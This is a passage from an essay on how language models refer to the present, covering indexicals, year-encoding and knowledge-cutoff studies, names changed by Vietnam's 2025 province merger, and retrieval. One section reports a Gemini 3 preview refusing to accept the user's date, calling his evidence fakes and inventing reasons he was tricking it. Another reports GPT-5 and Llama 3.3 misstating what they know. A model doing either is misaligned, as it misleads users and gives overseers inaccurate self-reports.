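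### A word with a rule instead of a bearer

Philosophers call words like "I", "here", "now" and "today" indexicals. What an indexical refers to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, depends partly on the context, such as the time and place of the speaker. On the standard theory, which is David Kaplan's, each indexical has a character, a rule that stays the same from one use to the next. Applied to a context c, the rule gives a referent:

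character of "now": c → the time of c

If two people say "It's raining now" an hour apart, they follow the same rule and refer to different times.

A name refers to the same person whenever someone writes it, so the chain of uses behind "Peano" leads to one man. With "now", speakers pass on only the rule that the word refers to the time when it is used. The writers of the training text used "now" for many different moments, and a model that answers a question next year should mean none of them. A frozen model can learn the rule from this text, but it cannot learn when someone will use the model.

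A speaker can refer to the present without knowing what time it is. In Washington Irving's story, Rip Van Winkle sleeps for twenty years, through the American Revolution, and wakes up still loyal to the king. If he says "George III rules here now", his statement is false because "now" refers to the day he woke up, even though he thinks it is twenty years earlier.

### The answering-machine puzzle

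On Kaplan's theory, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, because a speaker is always where she is when she speaks. "I am not here now" should therefore always be false. Yet people used to record this sentence on their answering machines, and callers learned something true from it. Sidelle (1991), in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, asked how this is possible. The answer depends on whether the recorded "now" refers to the time of recording or the time of hearing.

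Sidelle suggests that by recording a message, the owner of an answering machine arranges to speak later. Someone who plants a bomb on a plane destroys the plane when the bomb explodes, even if he is thousands of miles away. In the same way, the owner speaks to each caller when the machine plays the message, so "now" refers, as usual, to the time of speaking.

The philosopher Stefano Predelli instead holds that the speaker's intentions determine the context. The owner of the machine intends the time of the call, while a tourist who writes "It is beautiful here now" on a postcard intends the time of writing. The intended time can differ from the time when the message is read. Suppose a woman expects her husband home at five and leaves him a note in the morning that says "Meet me at the station in an hour", but he reads it at seven. On Predelli's view, she has asked him to be there at six.

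Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, objects that this lets a speaker's intentions determine too much. He imagines shouting "I am not here now" to his office-mate's students, intending "I" to refer to the office-mate, who is at home ill. It seems wrong to count his statement as true. He proposes that each recording technology acquires its own convention, so that "now" refers to the time of playback on an answering machine and the time of writing on a postcard. Such conventions take time to develop. In a video will, a person can say "Today I met with my lawyer" or "Today you all received a phone call". Both sound acceptable, although "today" refers to the day of recording in the first and the day of viewing in the second.

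*On Detonating* (2025) compares a written "now" to a bomb with a trigger. The writer sets a condition, such as somebody reading the note, and "now" refers to the time when that condition is met. Unlike Sidelle's account, this one doesn't require us to determine when the writer performed the speech act. *On Detonating* argues that this time may be as hard to determine as the time of a killing when the victim dies days after the shot.

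### What a chatbot's "now" refers to

Suppose a model trained in 2024 answers a question in 2026 with "The year is now 2024". The answer is false even under Kaplan's original rule, on which "now" refers to the time of utterance, because the model composes the answer in 2026. If the answer were a recording made in 2024, one could argue that "now" refers to the time of recording and that the sentence is true, but training doesn't store this answer for later playback.

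The rival theories agree that "now" refers to the time of the conversation, here 2026. On Sidelle's theory, the developers arranged in 2024 for utterances that would take place in 2026, though they didn't know which ones. On Predelli's, the reference depends on somebody's intentions. If the model has none, the relevant intentions are the developers', and they presumably want users to take "now" as the time of the conversation. On Michaelson's, it depends on a convention, and chatbots may be too new to have a settled one. But a chatbot often adds a phrase like "as of my last update", which would be pointless if "now" already meant the training cutoff. On the trigger account, the natural condition is that the model produces the reply, which also happens in 2026.

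So the sentence is a false claim about 2026. A frozen model can therefore refer to the present without tracking it, as Rip Van Winkle does. The historian who runs an old model to learn how people wrote in its day may be an exception, since on Predelli's view her intention could change the context.

Sidelle remarks that the puzzle arises even without the word "now", because a present-tense verb already indicates the time of utterance. A model's verb tenses can therefore reveal which year it treats as the present, without anyone asking it.

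### The year in a model's verbs

This is the method of van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and measured the probability of each possible next word. After "In 1960 there", a model favours "was". For years well in the future it favours "is", "are" or "will". The tense-based year is the earliest year y for which

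P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

The team measured the tense-based year in 13 base models, which have been through pretraining only. It differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was exactly right for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated versions of documents, differed by an average of 2.71 years for the same models. The past-to-future shift also appeared with other sentence openings.

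The training text explains this. People write "In 2022 there will be" before 2022 and "In 2022 there was" afterwards, so the year at which the more common tense switches from past to future depends on when most of the text was written. The team checked this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public and whose pretraining has two stages with different text. Depending on how the team counted, the combinations of years and tenses in the first stage's text implied a current year of 2017 or 2020, and those in the second stage's text implied 2023 or 2024. The current year implied by two versions of the model also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

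### The year a model states

In its other task, the team asked for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?". Before post-training, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave answers averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on sample dialogues, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 to every prompt.

To find out why, the researchers altered the dialogues. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but it gave the year as 2021. When they added 200 to all the years, the model answered 2223. So learning to follow instructions made the answers consistent, and the years in the dialogues largely determined which year the model gave.

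After ordinary fine-tuning, the year the model stated and the year implied by its use of tense were both within about a year of the cutoff. Someone who saw only these outputs might conclude that the model had a single representation of the current year.

### Attempts to move both years

If the year a model states and the year implied by its use of tense were linked, changing one should change the other. The team first tried to change both with a system prompt, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. The prompt read "The current year is" followed by a target year, and they tested every year from 1900 to 2250. In a version of the small OLMo 2 that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt, the stated year matched the target in 94.6% of trials, but the tense-based year matched in only 1.7%. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

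They also fine-tuned the model on dialogues with shifted years, and used weight editing, which changes selected weights to alter a particular association. The results for two of the eight target years they compared show the pattern:

| Method | Stated year, target 1988 | Tense-based year, target 1988 | Stated year, target 2041 | Tense-based year, target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
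| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Editing the link between year and tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the year implied by the model's use of tense forwards but not back. This tense-based year was 2020 for all four targets before 2020, 2050 for a target of 2058, and 2022 for a target of 2223. Editing the link between year and tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, while the year the model stated stayed at 2022 or 2023.

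The figure of 1.7% understates how well prompting would work in ordinary use, where a company needs to tell its model that a year or two has passed, not that it is 1900. The tense-based year was always from 2019 to 2030, so it could match only those twelve targets, and it matched six of them (1.7% of 351). Some of these matches may not have been due to the prompt, because the tense-based year would have been close to 2023 anyway. But when the target was 2029, both years came out as 2029.

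Nine larger or more recent models gave mixed results. With a date in the prompt, the largest Qwen 3.5 model (27 billion parameters) stated the target year in every trial, and its tense-based year matched the target in 53.3%. The 9-billion-parameter version also stated the target year every time, but its tense-based year matched in only 1.1% of trials. In one Gemma 3 model, the tense-based year matched more often than the stated year (39.9% against 23.1%). The two match rates differ in most of these models, but which is higher varies, and model size alone doesn't predict the gap. All nine models are probably much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026.

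### Evidence for separate mechanisms

The team searched the activations of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for a direction that links a year to a tense. They ran the model on a sentence with one year and replaced the component along this direction with its value from a run with another year. When they did this at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22, the predicted verb changed tense to match the other year. With a random direction, the prediction was right in 14% of cases, which is the share in which the tense was not supposed to change.

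In the early layers, the exchange also worked with numbers from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is". The direction in those layers seems to represent the size of any number that looks like a year. In later layers the exchange no longer worked with such numbers, so the state had apparently become specific to dates.

The researchers switched off parts of the network's computation to see which ones affected the stated year. The parts that mattered differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and they often belonged to the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time. The researchers found no common pathway and concluded that the stated year does not depend on the mechanism behind the tense-based year.

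The editing results support this conclusion by reasoning also used in neurology. If one injury damages speech but spares reading, and another does the reverse, neurologists infer that the two abilities depend on partly separate systems. But the researchers fitted each edit to sentences of one kind, so an edit could succeed on those sentences by changing a late step towards the answer while leaving a shared representation of the year untouched. A better test would alter the activations that carry the date from the system prompt and check whether the verbs and the stated year change together.

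### What the two states represent

The causal-historical theory explains how "2023" in a model's reply refers to a particular year, and how the model could inherit the rule for "now". It adds little to an account of the model's internal states.

On an informational theory, the tense state carries information about when people wrote the training text. The outermost ring of an oak beam similarly carries information about the year someone felled the tree, but nobody would conclude that the beam represents that year as the present. The stated year carries information about the dates in the sample dialogues, or about the date in the prompt if there is one. If software fills in that date from a working clock, the stated year changes when the real year does, so it tracks the present through the clock and the prompt.

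On a function-based theory, what a state represents depends on what training selected it to do. In pretraining, the right verb depended on how the year in the sentence related to when the author was writing. For example, the future tense is correct for 2018 in an article from 2015. So the function of the tense state is plausibly to match the verb to the author's position in time, with the end of the training period as the default when the text gives no clue. On this reading, the state does not misrepresent anything when someone uses the model in 2026, because it doesn't represent any year as the time of the conversation. It could be wrong only about when a particular author was writing. Fine-tuning, however, rewarded the stated year as an answer to users who asked what year it was, so its function is more plausibly to give the user's year. If the model still answers 2023 in 2026, the stated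 year is wrong. It is also wrong if judged by its deployment function, which depends on the chatbot's present job.

The philosopher John Perry described a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and knows it starts at noon. At noon he is still in his office, and he gets up only when he realises that it is noon now. This belief connects what he knows about the timetable with what he does. If a concept of the present is whatever makes this connection, a model has one to the extent that a single state affects its verb tenses, its calculations of people's ages and its judgement of which scheduled events are over. The small OLMo 2 doesn't seem to meet this standard, because a new date changes its answer about the year but usually not its verb tenses.

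A model's factual answers suggest still other years. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Before fine-tuning, 4% of the answers were correct for 2023, and 81% named a real but older instance. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half the time. The team also tested which tense the models preferred when given a year. When they replaced the year with an event, such as the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, the models preferred the past tense even for future events.

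However, people are inconsistent too. In January many of us write last year's date on a form, although we would give the right year if asked. We still have one concept of the present, because we recognise the slip and correct it. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a model would revise its verbs if someone pointed out the clash. Their results show that two of the model's habits do not automatically agree, but not that the model has no way to reconcile them.

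### Where a model's knowledge ends

The answers about recurring events fit other evidence that a model's knowledge becomes sparser before its official cutoff. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered in advance, such as who was shot outside a particular New York hotel. They looked for dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped.

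For xAI's Grok 4, the drop came in late 2024, consistent with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when the team asked the model for its cutoff, it answered November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, according to Pęzik and colleagues, but its scores dropped in September 2023, and it gave its cutoff as September 2021. That was the widely publicised cutoff of early versions of ChatGPT, so the model may have been repeating training text about an older model.

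Some models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell for events from February 2023 and again, almost to zero, for events from December 2024. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about the period in between. This may reflect separate stages of training, but training a model to be cautious about recent events could produce a similar pattern. Earlier work by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, which Pęzik and colleagues summarise, traced early effective cutoffs to duplicate documents and to old pages in newer collections of web text.

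A model's apparent cutoff also depends on the subject. Pęzik and colleagues put the likely cutoff of Llama 3.3 at October 2023, close to the official December 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on American interest rates, share prices and economic statistics, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A single cutoff date can't describe both results. News stories appear in many documents, while a month's exchange rate may appear in few.

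### Knowing at a date and claiming to know

Qian and colleagues built their test for people who check financial forecasts against past data. If a model has already learned a share's price in January 2021, its "prediction" of that price is worthless. The test has 2,226 dated facts. In one version of each question, the model picks a value from a short list. In another, every value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

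GPT-5 was right on 76% of the facts that a simple strategy, such as repeating last month's figure, could not answer. Guessing would give about 27%. Yet it chose an option stating that it knew the answer for only 38% of the full set. When it chose an option stating that it was guessing, it was still right on 61% of the corresponding plain questions. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error, choosing options stating that it knew the answer for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

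When "Assume that today is" and a past date were added to the prompt, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome already in 1% of cases, down from 39% without the date, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. For example, with the date set to the last day of 2020, it picked an option that disclaimed any knowledge of Intel's closing price for January 2021 but gave the correct price, $55.51.

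GPT-5's gap was widest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5%. The gap is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. A person may recognise the right price in a list of four without being able to recall it, and would reasonably call the choice a guess. Still, the result resembles the one about tense, in that a date in the prompt changes the behaviour that explicitly concerns the date but leaves much of what the model learned in training unchanged.

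Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Assume today is" holds back later facts less well than an explicit instruction to use only earlier information, and that a date works better before the question than after it. Never training a model on later facts keeps them out more reliably. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes a series of small models, each trained only on text up to the end of a given year. It also reports that a model trained on text up to 2022, then trained further on older text, still showed some familiarity with national leaders two years before they took office.

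### A model that rejected the date

A model with no date in its input can't know what year it is, but it can make a better guess than its training cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1's training data end in June 2026, and its guaranteed year of service begins that September. If questions arrive evenly over that year, the average one comes about eight months after the data end, so the model's best single guess is early 2027. This estimate needs no current information, only the general fact that people use models for some time after training them.

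Models have not always reasoned this way. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for important events of December 2024. The reply treated that month as the future, although Google's documentation gave a cutoff of June 2025.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. In a post quoted by van Adrichem and colleagues, he reported that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept making up reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it recent articles and pictures, it called them fakes. Karpathy suspected he had been given an early version with an outdated system prompt. He later noticed he had left the search tool off, and once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

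The model's suspicion had some basis, since users do type false dates and it could not tell a genuine article from an invented one by the text alone. But it was wrong to treat a later year as unlikely, because a model in use should expect one.

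## Vietnam's merged provinces and their names

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces and province-level cities to 34. It also abolished all 696 districts and cut the number of wards, rural communes and townships from 10,035 to 3,321. Eleven provinces stayed as they were. The National Assembly merged the other 52 into 23, each named after one of the provinces it combined. Twenty-nine names therefore disappeared from the list of provinces, and 23 now refer to larger territories.

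Ho Chi Minh City is the best known of the 23. It now includes the former provinces of Bình Dương and Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, and has about 14 million people and more than three times its old area. A model whose training text ended in 2024 and its readers in 2026 both use the name "Ho Chi Minh City", but they may be talking about different cities because the bearers of the names in Vietnam changed. This difficulty didn't arise with Peano, who was long dead, or with Pennsylvania, which was the same state after its governor changed.

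### One city enlarged or a new city

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Resolution No. 202/2025/QH15* (2025) merges the three units "into a new city named Ho Chi Minh City". The Vietnamese text, *Nghị quyết số 202/2025/QH15* (2025), also has the words for "new city", so the phrase was not introduced in translation. If the wording is taken literally, the old city ceased to exist and another was given its name.

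Other official usage, however, suggests that Ho Chi Minh City remained the same city after the merger. In December 2025, the assembly's *Nghị quyết số 260/2025/QH15* (2025) amended a 2023 resolution on policies for developing Ho Chi Minh City. If the old city no longer existed, it would be odd to amend its rules to govern a different one. Newspaper usage is less conclusive. Before the merger, Lao Động's *Ho Chi Minh City and Binh Duong no longer have the same* used "Ho Chi Minh City" for the existing city and "the new Ho Chi Minh City" for the merged one, but people also speak of "the new Berlin" without meaning a second city.

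Ho Chi Minh City seems to be the same city after the 2025 merger, only larger. Cities usually survive growth. Berlin absorbed its suburbs in 1920 and became about thirteen times as large, and nobody thinks the city was founded that year. One can also hold that a legal unit ended in 2025 while the city itself grew.

Gia Lai is a harder case. It was a landlocked highland province until the assembly merged it with Bình Định, on the coast. The merged province is called Gia Lai, but its administrative centre is Bình Định's old capital. The statement "Gia Lai has no coast" used to be true, and it is now false if the old province survived the merger. If it did not survive, a model that repeats the statement is describing a province that no longer exists.

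Bình Dương province no longer exists, and its name now belongs to a ward of about 100,000 people in the former provincial capital. A model trained in 2024 uses "Bình Dương" for the province, but a resident who says today that she lives in Bình Dương may mean the ward.

### Madagascar

A name can also come to refer to something else without anyone deciding that it should. Gareth Evans used "Madagascar" in 1973 to argue that this possibility refutes a simple causal theory of names. Michaelson (2022) gives a slightly simplified version of the case in *The Vagaries of Reference*. Up to the thirteenth century, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the name from sailors and meant to use it for the same place they did, but he came to believe that the place was an island. His readers adopted the name with the same intention, and mapmakers drew a large island off the coast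 and labeled it "Madagascar". Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached a large island there, and in Michaelson's version he concluded from his maps that it was Madagascar.

Everyone in this story intends to keep the name's reference, as Kripke requires. The chain leads back to the mainland, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island, so an unbroken chain of such intentions is not enough to preserve reference. John Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, traced the actual history and placed the decisive shift in the sixteenth century.

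Kripke replied in an addendum to *Naming and Necessity* that people use names to communicate, so they ordinarily intend to use a name as they received it. But once a whole community uses "Madagascar" for the island, its present intention to refer to the island overrides the name's distant link to the mainland. In a discussion published in 1974 and quoted in Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change*, Kripke added that the shift happens when a mistaken use becomes habitual and common, and that it is then illegitimate to trace the chain back past the shift.

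Noonan objects that Kripke must then explain why names don't change their reference more often. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen his theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. Someone who knows only that "Gödel proved the theorem" intends to speak of the person who proved it, but Kripke says she refers to Gödel, not Schmidt. Burgess answers that later users of "Madagascar" are acquainted with the island, directly or through others, whereas the speaker in the Gödel story has no acquaintance with Schmidt. Noonan thinks that acquaintance isn't essential, and that the speaker's word still refers to Gödel because she wants to conform to other speakers, which a descriptivist could also explain.

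Michael Devitt's solution is that a name is attached to its bearer many times. When a person perceives a thing and names it, a causal link forms between the name and the thing. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, calls this link a grounding, a narrower sense of the word than in "referential grounding". Later uses of the name in the presence of its bearer reinforce this link. As Michaelson explains the theory, the sailors who said "Madagascar" while looking at the island counted against the old reference, and eventually enough people did so for the name to shift. Michaelson complains that this requires a complicated system for weighing old uses against recent ones. The theory also implies that the sailors kept saying false things about the African mainland for some time after they had landed.

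Under both Kripke's reply and Devitt's, a name's reference can't shift for a model with frozen weights. The weights can't acquire a new habit, and every grounding behind the model's "Ho Chi Minh City" took place before the training cutoff. If the merged city were a different thing from the old one, people would come to use the name for the merged city, but the model's use would still refer to the old one.

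But we can't determine from groundings whether the merged city is a different city from the old one. A tourist who said "Ho Chi Minh City" in Bến Thành market on June 30, 2025, was looking at the same stalls as one who said it on July 1. The difficulty resembles Ostertag's point that oxygen has been present at every naming of water. To decide whether there is one city or two, we need an account of what it takes for a city to survive, which no theory of names provides.

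### Deference to present speakers

If the model can't adjust when a name comes to cover a different area, it might still defer to people who have. Putnam's speakers rely on experts to determine which trees are elms. In the same way, a model that knows nothing of the merger might use "Ho Chi Minh City" to refer to whatever Vietnamese people now call by that name.

Devitt gives a reason to doubt this. Like Koch, he thinks a speaker needs the intention to keep a name's reference only when she learns the name, and he complains that philosophers often misread Kripke as requiring it at every use. She need not defer to anyone afterwards, or even remember borrowing the name. This makes reference easier for a frozen model, but it ties the names it uses to the people who wrote the training text, not to speakers in 2026.

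The prompt can also connect a model's words to the present city. If a user asks in 2026 how many people live in Ho Chi Minh City, she uses the name as people currently use it. When the model replies, "It has about nine million", "it" plausibly refers to whatever she was asking about, as it would in a conversation between two people. A frozen model can therefore refer to the present city even though the question contains no news of the merger. This connection is missing when the model introduces the name itself, for example in a list of Asian ports.

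This assumes that a model can defer to the person it is talking to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it has the necessary intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the question as partly empirical and calls for tests of whether models can meet Kripke's and Putnam's conditions when they interact with people.

### Slow switching and memory

In 1988 Tyler Burge described a person who is moved from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. When she first says "water" there, she is still thinking about H2O, but after years of drinking the local liquid, XYZ, and talking about it with the locals, she is thinking about XYZ. Michaelson adapts the case to a hermit who falls asleep in Madagascar and wakes up in an exact duplicate of it. Most philosophers judge that his "Madagascar" will refer to the duplicate only after quite some time.

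A name's reference switches slowly because new interactions have to build up and outweigh old ones. A frozen model interacts with people in post-merger Vietnam every day, but these interactions don't change its weights, so on this account the reference of the names it uses will never switch.

Paul Boghossian used slow switching to raise a problem about reasoning. Suppose Peter once met the singer Pavarotti swimming in a lake in New Zealand. Peter later moves to Twin Earth without noticing, and years afterward he hears the local Pavarotti sing. He concludes that the singer he heard once swam in that lake. His reasoning seems faultless to him, but "Pavarotti" refers to different men in the two premises.

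A chatbot could make the same mistake. Suppose a user tells it that Ho Chi Minh City has 14 million people and asks for the population density. If the model divides by the old area it learned in training, about 2,100 square kilometres, it will answer roughly 6,700 people per square kilometre instead of about 2,070. The model has equivocated like Peter if the merged city is a new bearer of the name, but has only used an outdated premise if it is the old city enlarged. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the error whether the reference changed.

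Boghossian's example assumes that Peter's memory is still about the original Pavarotti, which some philosophers dispute. Burge holds that memory normally preserves the content of the earlier thought. Peter Ludlow argued that a memory's content depends on the community the person belongs to when recalling it, so that after a switch even childhood memories of water are about XYZ. If Burge's view carries over to weights, what they stored in 2024 about "Ho Chi Minh City" keeps its 2024 content. On Ludlow's view, that content could change without any change in the weights, but only if being used by a community is enough to belong to it. Mandelkern and Linzen had no decisive argument that a model belongs to the linguistic community that produced its training text, and showing that it belongs to a later one is no easier.

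### Later usage and earlier meaning

Henry Jackman defends temporal externalism, the view that what people mean now depends partly on how their community later uses its words. An example from Mark Wilson makes this seem less strange. An isolated people see an aeroplane for the first time, in flight, and call it a bird. If they had first found it on the ground, they might have called it a house. In either case they would think they were using the word in its old sense. Their earlier usage hadn't settled whether "bird" covered aeroplanes, so a temporal externalist can say that later usage settles what the word had meant all along.

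Michaelson defends a similar view about names, which he calls Futurism. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because of what other musicians did later. Likewise, Dias's use of "Madagascar" counts as the start of a new practice rather than a mere mistake because people went on using the name for the island. His use may also have belonged to the old practice, in which case it had no single referent for a while. Michaelson applies Futurism only to unintended namings, so it doesn't cover an act of parliament. He concedes that many people will find the view highly counterintuitive.

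In 2024 nobody needed to decide whether "Ho Chi Minh City" stood for a legal unit with fixed borders or for a city that could outgrow them. On Jackman's broader view, if people go on treating the merged city as the old one enlarged, then in 2024 the name already stood for a city that could grow, and the model learned it with that reference. This would add no information to the model's weights, so the model would still give the old population.

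### Whether a model knows the new map

An outdated answer about Vietnam can have several causes. If a user asks how many people live in Bình Dương and means the ward, an answer in the millions describes the former province of the same name. If she asks which province her village is in, the model may identify the right village but name the province it used to belong to. The model may also have learned about the merger but still name the old province because it fails to use that knowledge.

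In *ViAdminShift*, Phan Binh Nguyen Lam and Nguyen Thai Anh tested whether models give outdated answers because they lack the new knowledge or because they don't use it. They gave 67 models the old address of a ward and asked in Vietnamese which province it was in. For example, the right answer for Hòa Hiệp commune in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, is now Ho Chi Minh City. Each question had a plain version, one that began with "as of" and a date one month after the reform, and one that began with "after the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the wards in the last version.

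At least 20 models did, a minimum because three others returned too many empty answers. Fourteen of the 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the plain questions. Giving the date without mentioning the reorganisation raised six of the 20 to 100% but helped others much less. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, reached 20% with the date and 78% when the question named the reorganisation.

Some answers named both the old province and the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province for 2% of the plain questions, but mentioned it in 86% of its answers, usually naming the old province first and then adding the change. Across the 14 models, the share of answers that named only the old province ranged from 14% to 100%.

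Wards whose province kept its name after the reform are a natural control group, because a model that changes its answer whenever a question hints at a change will get them wrong. For most of the models that had learned about the reform, including GPT-6 and most of the Claude models, the cues changed accuracy on these wards by at most three percentage points. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost about 20 points because they assigned unaffected wards to neighbouring provinces.

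Naming the reorganisation in the question also lets a model answer correctly by guessing a plausible neighbouring province. MiniMax-M3, which wasn't counted as having knowledge of the reform, went from no correct answers to 43% when the question named it. Three such models gained at least 19 points this way, but they got at most 8% right when the question gave only a date. Giving only a date is therefore the fairer test of whether a model has learned about the reform but doesn't use that knowledge.

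The full benchmark of 7,995 questions also distinguishes changes to a ward from changes to its province. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform correctly answered 73–91% of the questions where neither had changed, and at most 1% where both had. Almost all the wrong answers in the second group matched the old map.

These results provide little evidence about what "Ho Chi Minh City" refers to. A ward in the middle of the old city was in "Ho Chi Minh City" before the reform and still is, so it belongs to the control group, and the same answer is correct whether the name refers to the old city or the enlarged one. Another benchmark question is which former units now make up the city. A model that answers only "Ho Chi Minh City" has missed the merger, but its answer could be a false description of the enlarged city or a true description of the old one.

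### Old names in the question

An old address in a question may lead to an outdated answer. Someone who asks about a commune in Xuyên Mộc district, which no longer exists, might want to know which province the district belonged to. The researchers therefore also asked about wards by their current names, without any district. They looked at 120 names that had existed before the reform as well.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly followed the old map when given old addresses, but they now put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. So their outdated answers may have been a reasonable reading of outdated questions. This explanation doesn't work for DeepSeek's model, which still gave the old province for 82% of the names.

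A model can also know about the merger without knowing all its consequences. GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could name, without any cue, the successor of all 29 provinces that had lost their names. But even when the question mentioned the reorganisation, they gave the right new ward in only 40%, 65% and 46% of cases respectively. Some mistakes that look like a failure to apply the reform are therefore gaps in what the model learned.

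### A date in the question or the system prompt

Companies often put today's date in the system prompt. The researchers compared this with putting a date in the question, using 80 addresses that left out the old province. With reasoning switched off, today's date in the system prompt had little effect on most models. Ten of the twelve still gave only the old province for 68–100% of the addresses.

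An "as of" date in the question lowered that share for all eight models tested, by 74 points in GPT-6, though the reduction for Tencent's HY4 was too small to be reliable. When the models reasoned before answering, seven of the eight gave no purely old answers. Both the wording and the position of the date matter. Moving the sentence "today is" followed by the date from the system prompt into the question helped six of the eight models, while an "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made one worse.

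The researchers suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the present, while a date in the question restricts the question to a particular time. Van Adrichem and colleagues similarly found that a date in the system prompt changed the year a model stated but usually not its verb tenses. For three Claude models, the Vietnamese word for "currently" worked about as well as a date in the question. These models apparently treated a plain present-tense question about an old address as not specifying a time.

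These date experiments were not part of the original plan, and each used a single run, so small differences mean little. A company that handles Vietnamese addresses would still benefit from putting the date in the question. A date-lookup tool is no substitute, because five of six models never used it when they weren't told to.

### Why the older fact wins

The same preference appears with office-holders. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another between 2010 and 2024, and compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the two names. They kept only cases in which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4.1–10.3% of these, depending on the model, the older name was more probable without the date and the newer one was more probable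 with it. A date prefix restored the newer name in 61–81% of such conflicts.

Hossain and colleagues then copied activations at the last word of the question from a run with a date into a run without one. This switched the preferred name in 72–85% of conflicts. They conclude that the preference lies in an identifiable group of upper layers. But in two of the four models the effect peaked in the last or second-to-last layer, where the copied activations may already contain most of the answer. The result shows that the network can produce the newer name, as the date prefix had already shown, but it is weaker evidence about where the preference arises.

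The other intervention shifted the activations in the direction that a date shifts them on average. This restored the newer name in 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random shift of the same size. The direction therefore matters, but random shifts also worked surprisingly often, which suggests that many of the preferences were slight.

Models may answer with older facts because those facts appear more often in the training text. Bình Dương had been a province since 1997, so writers had almost three decades to mention it before the merger. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models answer French trivia questions about history better than questions about recent decades, and suggests that encyclopaedias and teaching materials repeat the older facts. Hossain and colleagues also favour this explanation, but they didn't follow a single model through training to test it.

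The preference weakens across successive models from one company. Of the 13 Claude models in the Vietnamese study, the four oldest lacked information about the reform. The nine later models had it, but seven of them gave only the new province for at most 10% of the plain questions, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for about half. This looks like slow switching spread over several models, each with fixed weights. In a model trained on text about both maps, "Bình Dương" has one history of use that leads to the province and another that leads to the ward. As with Dias's "Madagascar", the name may have no single referent until a question makes one of those uses relevant.

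## The retrieved page that contradicts memory

Llama 2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 because it had only its weights and the question to go on. If its input had also included a 2023 news report naming Josh Shapiro as governor, the model would have had two conflicting records, one in its weights and one in its input, each accurate when written. Chatbots with web search are often in this position, and the retrieved page may be newer or older than the record in the weights.

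### From the question to the answer

A retrieval system needs preparation before anyone asks a question. In the usual method, which *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes, software cuts the documents into chunks, such as paragraphs, and indexes them in a vector database. A small neural network computes a vector for each chunk, and chunks on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the network computes a vector for it too, and the database returns the chunks that match best. If u is the question's vector and v a chunk's, the usual measure is

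cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which equals 1 when the two point the same way. Nothing in this measure depends on whether a chunk is still true. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, imagine a doctor asking such a system about a patient's risk of an irregular heartbeat. The records hold two potassium readings, one from yesterday and one from six months ago, and the older one may rank higher because its wording is closer to the question.

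The software then copies the best chunks into the prompt beside the question. Instead of f_Θ(question), the model computes

a = f_Θ(question, passage)

with the same weights Θ as before.

An agent that searches the live web takes more steps. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set-up in which the model requests a search and receives ten results with short extracts. It can then request a whole page, which the model filters for passages relevant to its current goal. The weights therefore influence which documents reach the model. If a model searches for "Governor Wolf 2024" because its training text named him, it may well find pages about Wolf.

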